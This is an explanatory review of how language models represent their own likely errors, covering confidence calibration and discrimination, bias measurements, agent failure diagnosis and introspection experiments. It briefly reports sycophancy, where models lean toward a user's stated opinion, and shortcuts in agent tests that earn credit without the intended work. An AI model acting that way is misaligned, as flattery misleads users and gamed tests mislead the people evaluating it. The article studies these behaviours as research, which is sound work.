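# Self-models of error: how a system's knowledge of its own likely mistakes can shape its reasoning before it starts

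## What it means to know one's own errors in advance

A self-model of error is a system's representation of its own likely mistakes, including when it makes them, what kind they are, how often they occur, and how they vary with its way of working. People use such models too. For example, a bookkeeper who knows she tends to swap digits when tired leaves the reconciliations for the morning. Researchers are now studying whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have any usable picture of where they go wrong, and whether that picture can change how they approach a task.

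Suppose someone gives a language model a thirty-year loan schedule and asks it to check the final balance. The model could work through the arithmetic in writing, month by month, or pass the figures to a calculator program. If it has learned that it makes a mistake in most calculations of that length, it has good reason to choose the calculator before writing anything. It might catch a mistake by checking its written work afterward, but that would require a full attempt first, and the check would rely on the same unreliable arithmetic.

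The slip in this example is an *error tendency*, a mistake that recurs under conditions we can state (here, long sums done in writing). A single wrong digit is only a failure. Working in writing and using the calculator are two *approaches*. An approach includes the length and form of the reasoning, the information the model considers, the checks it plans and the tools it uses. Declining the task is also an approach.

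### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. In *Metamemory*, an influential account from memory research, Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognition into two levels. The object-level does the task itself, such as memorising a vocabulary list or adding a column of numbers, while the meta-level holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, changes or stops the work.

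Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. A system may notice that a calculation is going badly and continue anyway, and an order to stop gives no information about how the calculation was going. When control does depend on monitoring, errors in monitoring cause errors in control. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students had to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test. They then recalled 49% of the items. The students' control worked, since they stopped when they felt ready, but they felt ready far too early.

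One part of this framework comes close to a self-model of error. Nelson and Narens supposed that a learner has a "metacognitive library", in effect a table with a row for each strategy and a column for each kind of item. Each cell holds the learner's estimate of how quickly that strategy works on that kind of item. If the cells held error rates instead, the table would contain what the model with the loan schedule needs to know, which is that it makes frequent slips when it does long sums in writing and few when it uses a calculator.

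Nelson and Narens related their library to the work of the developmental psychologist John Flavell, who in 1979 had divided metacognitive knowledge into knowledge of persons, tasks and strategies. Knowledge of persons includes beliefs about oneself, such as the belief that one is careless with figures. Knowledge of tasks covers what makes some tasks harder than others, and knowledge of strategies covers which methods suit which goals. Flavell thought that most metacognitive knowledge combines these types, and the loan example supports this. "I slip on long sums when I do them in writing" includes a person, a task and a strategy. Without the task, the statement would express only general modesty and would not indicate when to use a calculator.

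The word "metacognition" has become looser in work on language models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition and reported that many researchers use the word for a model simply reviewing and revising its output. Such revision can be useful, but it doesn't require the model to know its likely errors before it starts.

### Some vocabulary for language models

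A language model reads and writes text in small pieces, or tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The *prompt* is the text it receives before it starts to write: the question, any instructions, any documents. To get from prompt to output the model runs the text through a stack of layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers into new ones. These intermediate numbers are its *activations*. Nobody can make sense of them by eye, so researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes in the activations and returns one quantity of interest. The probe that Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses to predict success has the form

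p(success) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To fit w and b, Kale needs a set of tasks on which the model's successes and failures are already known.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. The *reasoning budget* is how much of this text a model may produce, and some providers offer it as a setting. GPT-5, for example, has a "reasoning effort" setting, which Servajean and Servajean (2026) left at medium, the default, in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*.

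A model's knowledge of its own errors can be stored in more than one place. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. A prompt does not change them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) puts the knowledge into the weights by training models on whether they know an answer. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) keeps it in a record of the model's own graded past episodes. For a new task, the method looks up similar episodes and checks how often they went well.

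### Before the attempt, after it, and in general

Researchers often use the word "confidence" for judgments that differ in their subject and in the information available for making them. Confidence in a finished answer comes after the work, when there is an answer to inspect. *In-advance confidence* is the probability of success that a system gives before it attempts a task, based only on the task itself. General knowledge of one's tendencies isn't about any particular task, so a system could report it without being given one.

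A few lines of prompt can determine whether a language model judges its confidence before or after answering. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the prompt for the earlier judgment contains only the question and the instruction "Do not solve it at all, simply reflect on your confidence". The later prompt contains the question, the model's own answer, and a request for the probability that the answer is correct.

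Kale borrows two terms from memory research, calling the earlier judgment a "feeling of knowing" and likening the later one to a "judgement of learning". These terms can be confusing because, for Nelson and Narens, a judgment of learning is itself a prediction of how one will do on a future test, and a feeling of knowing concerns an item the person cannot currently recall. Sharing a name with either is not enough reason to apply findings about people to language models.

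Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, pointed to several lines of evidence that people rely on different cues or resources when they judge their performance before a task and after it. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, had 26 people say, over 600 trials each, whether a target was present among six striped patches. When someone's confidence after a trial was one standard deviation higher relative to their own average, the odds that they had been right were about 1.8 times as high. For confidence given before the trial, the figure was 1.08, which the study could not distinguish from no relation. But participants with higher average confidence were also more accurate, even when they gave their ratings beforehand. Participants seem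 to have had some idea of how accurate they were overall, but little or no idea of which trials they were about to get wrong.

That result is weaker evidence against in-advance confidence than it seems, because the participants gave their early ratings before they saw the patches and had no information about the coming trial. A language model asked for its confidence before it answers already has the whole question, so it should be able to do better.

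*Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* distinguishes "local" confidence in one decision from "global" estimates of how well one performs, and asks how people form global estimates from local confidence. A system that chooses its approach in advance must also work in the other direction, by recognising that a general tendency applies to the task at hand. If it knows only that its confidence before starting is 40%, it can tell that it may fail, but not whether a calculator, a longer chain of thought or a refusal would help. Knowing that it tends to make mistakes when it works out long sums in writing gives it a reason to use the calculator.

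### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two different ways. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match the actual rate of success. *Discrimination* means giving higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

A model that will succeed at seven of ten tasks is perfectly calibrated if it gives each task a 70% chance of success, but those estimates don't show which three it will fail. If it instead gives 95% to each of the seven successes and 85% to each of the three failures, its discrimination is perfect, because every success ranks above every failure. Its calibration is poor, though, because it fails all three tasks to which it gave 85%.

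The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the tasks by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The ideal score is 0. The model that gave 70% confidence throughout scores 0, and the one that gave 95% and 85% scores 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

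The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Seven successes and three failures, for example, make 21 pairs. If all ten had 70% confidence, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. If the successes had 95% and the failures 85%, every pair is in the right order and the AUROC is 1.

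Most real models fall between these. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance of success on six tasks and succeeds at five of them, and gives itself 60% on the other four and succeeds at two. Pairing each success with each failure makes 21 pairs. Counting ties as halves, the success has the higher estimate in 14.5 of them, for an AUROC of about 0.69. Many published results for language models are near this figure.

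For choosing an approach, good discrimination is harder to obtain than good calibration. Under a rule that sends a task to the calculator whenever confidence is below 80%, the model that gives 70% for everything would send all ten tasks, including the seven it could have done unaided. Any other cut-off would also send either all of them or none. The model that gives 95% and 85% would send none, but raising the cut-off to 90% would sort its tasks perfectly. Anyone with a set of graded answers can rescale a model's confidence to match its success rate, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 questions set aside for the purpose. Such rescaling keeps the order of the confidences, so it doesn't change the AUROC. Calibration still matters when a tool is slow or expensive, because whether it is worth calling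 depends on the actual chance of failure.

Timing and training can each change the AUROC a great deal. Kale measured 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 before it attempted mathematical problems and 0.79 afterwards. The models trained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reached about 0.75. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the reward models used in such training tend to favour confident replies.

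Comparing the AUROC of two different models is riskier. Servajean and Servajean object that a model that is better at the task has more information on which to base its confidence, so a higher AUROC may reflect only skill at the task. They prefer a measure from psychology, meta-d′, which is the sensitivity an ideal observer would need at the task to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's actual sensitivity (d′) gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings used all the information available. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored below 1 on three two-way tasks, such as telling whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence.

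Meta-d′ is a limited remedy because, as Cacioli (2026) points out in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, it needs a choice between two alternatives, which open questions do not offer. Every measure of self-knowledge also depends on the answers being graded correctly. An early version of Cacioli's study reported that the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence revealed about its errors. But the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, and the finding did not hold once the grading was corrected.

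### Words, activations and behaviour

A model may state its self-model of error in words, such as "I am 60% sure" or "I often make mistakes on long sums". The self-model may instead be detectable only by probing the model's activations, or only from its behavior, for instance if it uses a calculator for long sums and never explains why.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, but it is rather coarse. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of the confidence figures models gave on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Probes tend to do better. Kale found that in five openly available models, probes beat the models' own advance confidence figures by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Some of that advantage presumably comes from the probes' training on graded examples, which the stated figures lacked. A probe also does not show whether the model uses the information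 it detects.

Behavioural tests avoid this problem because they count only knowledge that the model acts on. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) built a game that doesn't ask the model how confident it is. The model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. A model with some sense of what it knows should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest. Many models did this, but only weakly. After Ackerman controlled for topic, length and other surface features of the questions, the correlation between answering a question correctly in an earlier test and keeping it in the game was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. However, a model's choices also reflect its habits. GPT-5 passed on questions so rarely that its choices probably understate what it could tell about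 itself.

The best evidence that a model's confidence influences its behavior, or in Nelson and Narens's terms that monitoring feeds control, comes from Kumaran and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 questions with four possible answers, measured confidence, and then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence the first time predicted abstaining the second time far more strongly than the difficulty or wording of the question did. For Gemma 3 27B, they also calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the activations as the model answered made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

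Their results also suggest that words and activations carry partly different information. The models' stated confidence was worse than their answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it improved predictions of abstention when combined with those probabilities. The researchers could decode more information from the activations just before the answer than either measure captured. These results concern a fairly simple decision, whether to answer or abstain. To choose the calculator over written arithmetic, a model would also need some estimate of how well it would do with each.

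## What a self-model of error has to record

A model's overall reliability isn't enough to determine whether it should work in writing or use a calculator. Suppose a model gets 40% of long sums wrong when it works in writing and 2% wrong when it uses a calculator. It gets 10% of word problems wrong in writing, but 25% wrong if it goes straight to the calculator, because it tends to set up the wrong sum. Half of its tasks are long sums and half are word problems.

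If the model does everything in writing, it fails on 25% of its tasks. If it uses the calculator for everything, it fails on 13.5%. Comparing only these totals would favor using the calculator throughout, even though the model does worse on word problems that way. Choosing the method to suit each task lowers the failure rate to 6%.

### Error rates by task and approach

The central quantity in a self-model of error is therefore

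P(error | task, approach)

which is the probability of an error given the kind of task and the way of tackling it. A single reliability score averages this quantity over whatever mix of tasks and approaches the model happened to meet. The score moves when the mix changes, even if the model stays the same, and it can't show which approach would have done better on a given task.

Measured error rates vary widely between models. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases, which are systematic distortions of judgment that psychologists first described in people. They worked with psychologists on 220 scenario templates, filled in each template in 25 ways, and wrote every scenario at five levels of detail. A program sorted the answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased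 answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model.

A self-model would need separate error rates for each kind of bias, which an overall average hides. GPT-4.1 gave biased answers about 18% of the time overall, but it showed confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes) in fewer than 1% of answers and representativeness bias (judging by resemblance to a stereotype) in 47%. A self-model that recorded only the 18% figure would make GPT-4.1 too careful about confirmation bias and not nearly careful enough about representativeness bias.

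The amount of detail in the prompt is part of the approach, and it had opposite effects on different biases. With the sparsest prompts, 28% of answers showed availability bias, which means judging something likely because an example comes easily to mind. Prompts that also listed the subtasks to work through reduced this to 13%. The same change raised overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character when circumstances may be the cause, from 33% to 48%. The average over all eight biases fell slightly, from 39% to 36%. Adding detail to every prompt because of that average would make answers worse on tasks that involve judging people.

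Knipper and colleagues wrote the scenarios to bring out biases, so the bias rates they measured are probably higher than in ordinary use. Their score also counts unrelated answers as resistance to bias, so it overstates the resistance of a weak model that misses the point of the question. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

A self-model of error also has to record task length. If a system makes a fatal mistake in 2% of its steps, it will fail about 18% of ten-step tasks and 87% of hundred-step tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs in which GPT-5 variants and Claude models worked on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. When they lengthened the tasks in a controlled way, the failure rate changed, and planning mistakes and forgotten constraints came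 to dominate. A system that extrapolated from its short tasks would therefore expect too few errors on long ones and prepare for the wrong kinds.

### What it takes to correct a bias

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what people need to keep a bias out of their judgments, and *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restated the conditions. People must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to correct it.

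Awareness is only the first item on this list, and the 1996 experiments suggest that it can achieve little alone. In the first study, students drew a slip of paper from a bag and then estimated how many countries belonged to the United Nations. Everyone in the anchoring groups drew the number 1,930. They gave higher estimates than students who drew no number, even though some had compared 1,930 only with the number of doctors in the local phone book. Across the experiments, people had difficulty avoiding the effect even when the researchers warned them about it. Wilson and colleagues had predicted this, because someone who knows that a stray number has affected an estimate still doesn't know how much to adjust it.

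Warnings have had very mixed results elsewhere. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib (2010), reviewed earlier experiments and found that awareness removed the bias in some, while in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a case of adjusting too little. Participants gave better ratings to options whose good points they had heard repeatedly. Warning them that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

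Adjusting too much for a bias, called overcorrection, can reverse it. People who have recently been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. But in experiments that Wilson and Brekke reviewed, people who realised that kindness was on their minds for an arbitrary reason often rated the stranger as less kind than they normally would. *Overcorrection* reports a similar result with job candidates. One candidate had two positive letters of recommendation, and another had the same two plus a negative letter that later turned out to be irrelevant. Participants preferred the second candidate, so they had adjusted for the negative letter by more than it had lowered their opinion. *Reactance to Transgressors* attributes such overcorrection to the difficulty of estimating how large a bias is.

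When a system has to get a particular answer right, it doesn't help that undercorrection and overcorrection could cancel out on average, because an adjustment of half the proper size and one of twice the proper size are both wrong. The canceling may help a statistician who pools many people's judgments, and it is presumably why, according to Econlib, an economist might take a mixture of the two errors as a sign of rationality.

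A self-model also needs to state the condition under which an error occurs. *The smell of bias* reports three studies with 333 undergraduates in total. Students who were told outright that the context was biasing their judgment and that they should correct for it did so under all conditions. Others, who were told to correct only if they felt that something might be biasing them, corrected when the source was obvious but not when it was subtle. A self-model that relies on the system to sense each bias as it happens will presumably miss the subtle ones too.

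We can't infer from experiments on students how often a language model will overcorrect. The reasoning behind Wilson and Brekke's conditions carries over more easily, since any system that tries to subtract a bias from its answer has to know the bias's direction and size. A system can sometimes avoid this problem by changing its approach. For example, if it never sees the stray number, the number can't bias its estimate, and nobody has to work out how large the bias would have been. The size still matters for deciding whether the change is worth the effort.

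### One complete entry

A usable entry needs a few more fields than Wilson and Brekke's conditions supply. The table below fills them in for a familiar error, a language model's preference for the first option in a list. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Example entry | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The task is to pick the better of two options, and they are close in quality | The system applies the remedy everywhere or nowhere |
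| Kind of error | The order of the options affects the choice | The system can't find a remedy that fits |
| Direction | Towards the option listed first | A correction may make the error worse |
| Size | Wrong on 8% of pairs when the better option comes first and on 32% when it comes second | The system corrects too little or too much |
| Error rate under each approach | One reading: 20%. Scoring each option on its own: 14%. Reading in both orders and keeping only a choice that wins both times: 3%, with 35% undecided | The system can't compare approaches |
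| Noticeable from inside? | Not from a single answer | The system waits for a warning sign that never comes |
| Remedy and its cost | Read the pair in both orders, which doubles the reading and leaves about a third of pairs undecided | The system can't tell whether the remedy is worth using |
| Date and source | A test on 500 graded pairs in September 2026, with the model version and the prompt | Nobody can tell whether the entry still applies |

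The 20% error rate for a single reading is the average of 8% and 32%, assuming the better option comes first half the time. If the model reads each pair in both orders, it chooses correctly both times with probability 0.92 × 0.68, or about 63%, and wrongly both times with probability 0.08 × 0.32, or about 3%. In the remaining 35% of cases the two readings disagree. This calculation treats the readings as independent. The model is likely to err again on a pair it has already got wrong, so a real test would probably find it wrong in both orders more than 3% of the time.

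Suppose the model had only the first three fields. It would know that it favours the first option when two are close, and it might start to mark the first option down. If it overcorrected, the error rates could reverse, to 32% when the better option comes first and 8% when it comes second. Its overall error rate would still be 20%. Anyone who watched only the overall rate would conclude that the warning had done nothing, when it had replaced a bias toward the first option with a bias toward the second.

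Shuffling the options leaves the error rate at 20%, but no option gains from where someone else placed it on the list. That could be enough for a system that ranks job applications and mainly has to be fair to the applicants, but it doesn't help a person who needs the right answer about one pair. An entry should therefore state whether its remedy removes errors or only spreads them evenly.

The field for whether a system can notice an error from inside resembles the detection rating in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an old engineering method for listing the ways a product or process can go wrong. Wang and colleagues based their categories of agent failure on this method, in which engineers usually rate each failure for its severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect. Detection matters for a self-model because it determines when the system has to act. A calculator call with a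 typing mistake usually returns an error message, so the system can try the call and repair it afterward. But a preference for the first option leaves no such trace in the answer, so the system has to choose its remedy before it begins.

### Too broad and too narrow

An entry also has to cover the right range of cases. "The order of information affects my answers" is too broad. It would make the model read every list twice, even a shopping list it only has to alphabetize, and it does not indicate which way to correct an answer. "I chose the first of two laptops although the second was better" is too narrow, because the model would not apply it when the next user asks about two phones.

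Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems on a large scale in *ProbeAgent*. They studied agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act over many steps, and collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and software. When they sorted 961 of these failures into eight fixed categories, 264 fell under "incomplete". Their own method, which groups failures by cause, spread the same 264 over 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action but never carried it out. Others had kept researching until the run ended, without creating the file they were supposed to deliver. Telling agents to set aside time for writing might help those that researched too long, but it would probably do little for those that never acted on their plans.

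Their method first links pairs of failures that seem to share a cause. It then requires the average similarity within a group to exceed the similarity between any member and any outside failure by a set margin. Without this requirement, chains of loosely similar failures merged, and one group contained 650 of the 961 failures. A margin of 0.20 produced 665 groups, only 38 of which contained more than one failure. The researchers used a margin of 0.02 for their main analysis. No margin is correct for every purpose, but a practical test for an entry is whether one remedy works for all the cases it covers.

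### From one failure to a tendency

A single failure doesn't justify an entry, however convincing the explanation for it sounds. An agent that omits a report may have a habit of stopping early, or it may have met an unusually awkward task. Huang and colleagues use experiments to distinguish these cases. For each failed run, a language model writes an explanation with four parts: the mistaken or missing action, the point in the task where the error occurred, the condition that triggered it, and the action that would have corrected it. These parts match some of the fields in the table above, but the explanation omits the size of the error, error rates under other approaches, and the effort the remedy takes.

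The system then builds *sibling tasks*, new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the surroundings. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and forgot to save the result, a sibling might have it query a database and save the result in another format. Before using a sibling, the system checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate reviewer agent also looks for shortcuts and missing instructions. The original agent then attempts the sibling, and a language model judges whether the same error recurs.

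The verdict depends on the share of siblings in which the error recurs. When at least three siblings are tested, an error that recurs in two-thirds or more of them counts as "agent behavior", which is an error tendency in the sense used here. One that recurs in none counts as "task-specific", and anything in between is "weak". With fewer than three siblings, the explanation stays "unverified".

Of the 119 explanations that reached sibling tests, 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. For 48 of the other 94, the error recurred in no sibling. For 26 it recurred weakly, and for 20 it recurred often enough to count as agent behavior. So about half of these 94 explanations described an error that did not recur in the tests, though each had seemed to fit the original run. A system that wrote an entry after every failure would presumably record many such errors, and it would take precautions against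 errors it has no tendency to make.

The verdict does not give an error rate. A sibling counts as a recurrence if the error appears in any of its three attempts. If attempts are independent and an error occurs in 30% of them regardless of context, it has a 66% chance of appearing in any one sibling and about a 73% chance of receiving the verdict "agent behavior" from three siblings. An error that occurs in 10% of attempts has about a 39% chance of appearing in none of the three siblings, in which case the rule would label it task-specific. An error that frequent can be serious in bookkeeping or medicine. Filling in the rate field would require running many more attempts and counting each one.

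Records of ordinary work are evidence that is easier to collect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, examined an agent that wrote down lessons as it worked through 500 tasks from Formula, a financial-reasoning benchmark. It failed on 142 of them. The researchers converted the description and diagnosis of each failure into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two failures as related if their lists had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Of the 142 failures, 115 (81%) were related to at least one later failure, about half to five or more, and 12% to at least twenty.

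The 81% is much higher than the share of explanations that passed ProbeAgent's test (20 of 94), but the two studies measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared texts, and two failures on the same financial benchmark will often have similar descriptions even when their causes differ. Each early failure also had many later ones it could match. Huang and colleagues deliberately changed the surroundings and required the same error to happen again. The count from DeepEdu-F is good evidence that failures cluster, but a poor estimate of how many come from a stable tendency. It also suggests that writing down a lesson often fails to prevent the next mistake of the same sort, since the agent had been recording lessons throughout.

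### Where entries come from

The most readily available source of information about a model's likely errors is text about AI in general. Language models' training data includes claims that such models miscount letters or agree too readily with the user. These claims can suggest which errors to look for, but they usually describe other models, often older ones. In tests by Knipper and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gave biased answers to 84% of the framing scenarios, in which the wording of a choice affects the decision, while o4-mini did so for 6%. A general warning about framing would be fair for Gemma but nearly useless for o4-mini. Text about AI also makes it harder to test whether a model can describe its own tendencies, since the model might just repeat what people say about models.

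Logged outcomes come from the system itself, on the tasks it really gets. Their main weakness is that they cover only the approach the system took. If a model always sends long sums to the calculator, its log can't show whether it has become good enough to work them out in writing. To find out, it would have to do some in writing now and then, preferably on tasks where a mistake does little harm.

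A person or program also has to identify what went wrong in each logged run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models do this badly on their own. The best of them, GPT-5.1, was only 18.15% accurate at identifying the type of failure in recorded runs. The paper's own system, which turns a run into a structured graph and then checks it against a list of rules, reached between 28% and 54% on a set of runs with deliberately planted failures. This is better, but automatic diagnosis at this accuracy would still record the wrong type of error in a large share of log entries.

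Nguyen and colleagues deal with part of this problem by storing a failure only when a task checker, never the language model, finds that the answer doesn't match the reference. This confirms that the failure happened, but a language model still writes the diagnosis stored with it, so the cause and remedy it proposes are guesses until someone tests them.

Accumulating entries can hurt a system's performance. Nguyen and colleagues studied an agent on FiNER, a financial benchmark. The agent could add lessons to its written "playbook" but never revise or remove them, and after 1,000 steps the playbook held 919 entries. Its accuracy on separate validation tasks peaked at 57% after 150 steps and ended at 7%, largely because the agent often no longer answered in the required form. The researchers suspect that irrelevant and competing rules had buried the instructions.

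Their own system counts how often each entry helped and how often it did harm. It can rewrite or merge entries, and delete those whose harmful count clearly exceeds the helpful one. Its final accuracy was 80.5% on Formula and 59.7% on FiNER, compared with 70.0% and 53.6% when the agent could only add lessons. The system also stores verified failures, so these results don't separate the benefit of editing the playbook from the benefit of a better record.

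Outside evaluation, unlike logs, can hold the task fixed and vary the approach, which is the most direct way to measure error rates by approach. Knipper and colleagues did this by writing every scenario at five levels of detail. But the tests can be faulty. In 1,451 rounds of building tests for ProbeAgent, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewer agent rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The most common fault was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work, which would make the measured error rate too low.

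Results can also fail to carry over to a new model version or to different software around the same model. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of agents that differed in only one of these respects. Four of the nine pairs shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. Related agents seem to have more errors in common, but an evaluator can't simply copy entries from one version to the next. Each entry therefore needs to include the version and the surrounding software as well as the date.

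Internal signals, such as answer probabilities and the output of a probe, are about the task at hand, so they can separate risky tasks from safe ones when no written condition does. Like a bare confidence figure, such a signal doesn't point to a remedy, but it could serve as the triggering condition of an entry, with the other fields coming from elsewhere. For the preference for the first option, published work on other models might suggest the error, and a controlled test would supply its direction, size and rates. The system's own log would show how often it meets two options close enough for the order to matter.

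## Testing whether a model can describe its own tendencies

Filling in a self-model of error from logs and controlled tests is slow, and asking the model would be much quicker. For example, researchers could ask how often it favours the first option when two are close. An accurate answer would give the size of the bias, and similar questions could cover hundreds of errors that nobody has had time to test. But the model might only be repeating what people write about AI, so researchers need a way to tell whether its answer describes its own behaviour.

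### The logic of the test

Researchers first measure what the model does under a chosen set of conditions. To measure a bias, they can run the same case twice and change only information that should make no difference. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The runs present the same dispute in the same words, except for the order of the two sides and which side the user claims as their own. If the model's verdict depended only on the content, it would be the same each time, so a difference between the verdicts measures the bias.

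Next, in a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model to predict or describe what it does, then compare its answer with the measurements. Suppose a model estimates that it gets 40% of long sums wrong in writing, and the measured rate is 38%. The estimate could come from self-knowledge or from recalling articles about how badly language models do arithmetic.

The test needs an outside predictor for comparison, usually a second model that has seen the same record of the first one's behaviour. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it may have *privileged self-knowledge*, which is information about its own behaviour that another model could not recover from the same inputs. If both predict equally well, the first model's answer may still be true, but it is not evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

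A model's accurate description of its own tendencies is useful whatever its source, but a description based on general knowledge about AI is less likely to be accurate if the model differs from most others or an update has just changed it.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, developed the version of this test that most later work builds on. They asked models hypothetical questions about their own responses, such as what the second character of the response would be if someone asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. If the model answers "Togo" when asked directly in a separate conversation, the correct prediction is "o". They also asked whether the model would continue a series with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

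The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model could give the answer itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". They also did not allow a chain of thought, because a model that could first write out its answer, such as "Togo", would only have to read off a letter.

Without training, the models did poorly. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task it had not seen in training. Accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o and to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

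The outside predictor was GPT-4o, trained on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. It predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time, compared with 48.5% for Llama itself. With the roles reversed, Llama was correct 36.6% of the time and GPT-4o 49.4%. Since each model was better than the other at predicting itself, the gap can't be due to one of them being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving noticeably after 10,000 examples, so more training data did not close the gap either. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

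The trained models could also predict how often they would give different answers, although they had trained only on their most likely answer to each question. For example, if a model answers "cat" 60% of the time when asked to name an animal, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer will be "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced its average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training another model on Llama's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

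In a second experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other questions, but gave it no practice at predicting its new behaviour. On questions where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had memorised facts about itself would have kept describing the old behaviour. If self-models of error worked like this, they could stay accurate after an update that makes a written entry out of date.

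Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out internally what they would answer and then extracting the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training also did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

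In one failure that bears directly on error tendencies, the models could not detect when their own answers leaned towards a user's opinion. To find this out by simulation, a model would presumably have to simulate itself with and without the opinion and compare the results, which is much harder than finding the second letter of "Togo".

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether a model shows privileged access when it predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. Llama and GPT-4o were trained on different data and behave differently, so Llama's predictions may match Llama's behaviour simply because both come from the same model. A very similar model might predict Llama's behaviour just as well. They therefore argue that the outside predictor should be as similar as possible to the model it predicts.

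Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. In the first experiment, the models judged pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one sentence grammatical and the other not. The researchers measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the sentences:

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

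The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one reply. If a model can inspect its own knowledge of grammar, its replies should match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

The more similar two models were, the better one model's replies matched the other's probabilities, but a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. An experiment on predicting the next word also gave no evidence of privileged access. The models understood the questions well enough to judge most sentences correctly, yet a model's replies and its probabilities agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

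The two sets of findings are compatible. Song and colleagues did not train their models to introspect, and Binder and colleagues also found little evidence of introspection before training. But the objection weakens the main comparison in *Looking Inward*, because none of the outside predictors was nearly identical to the model being predicted. It is less of a problem for the experiment in which a model's behaviour was changed, since that still shows that a model's predictions can follow its current behaviour.

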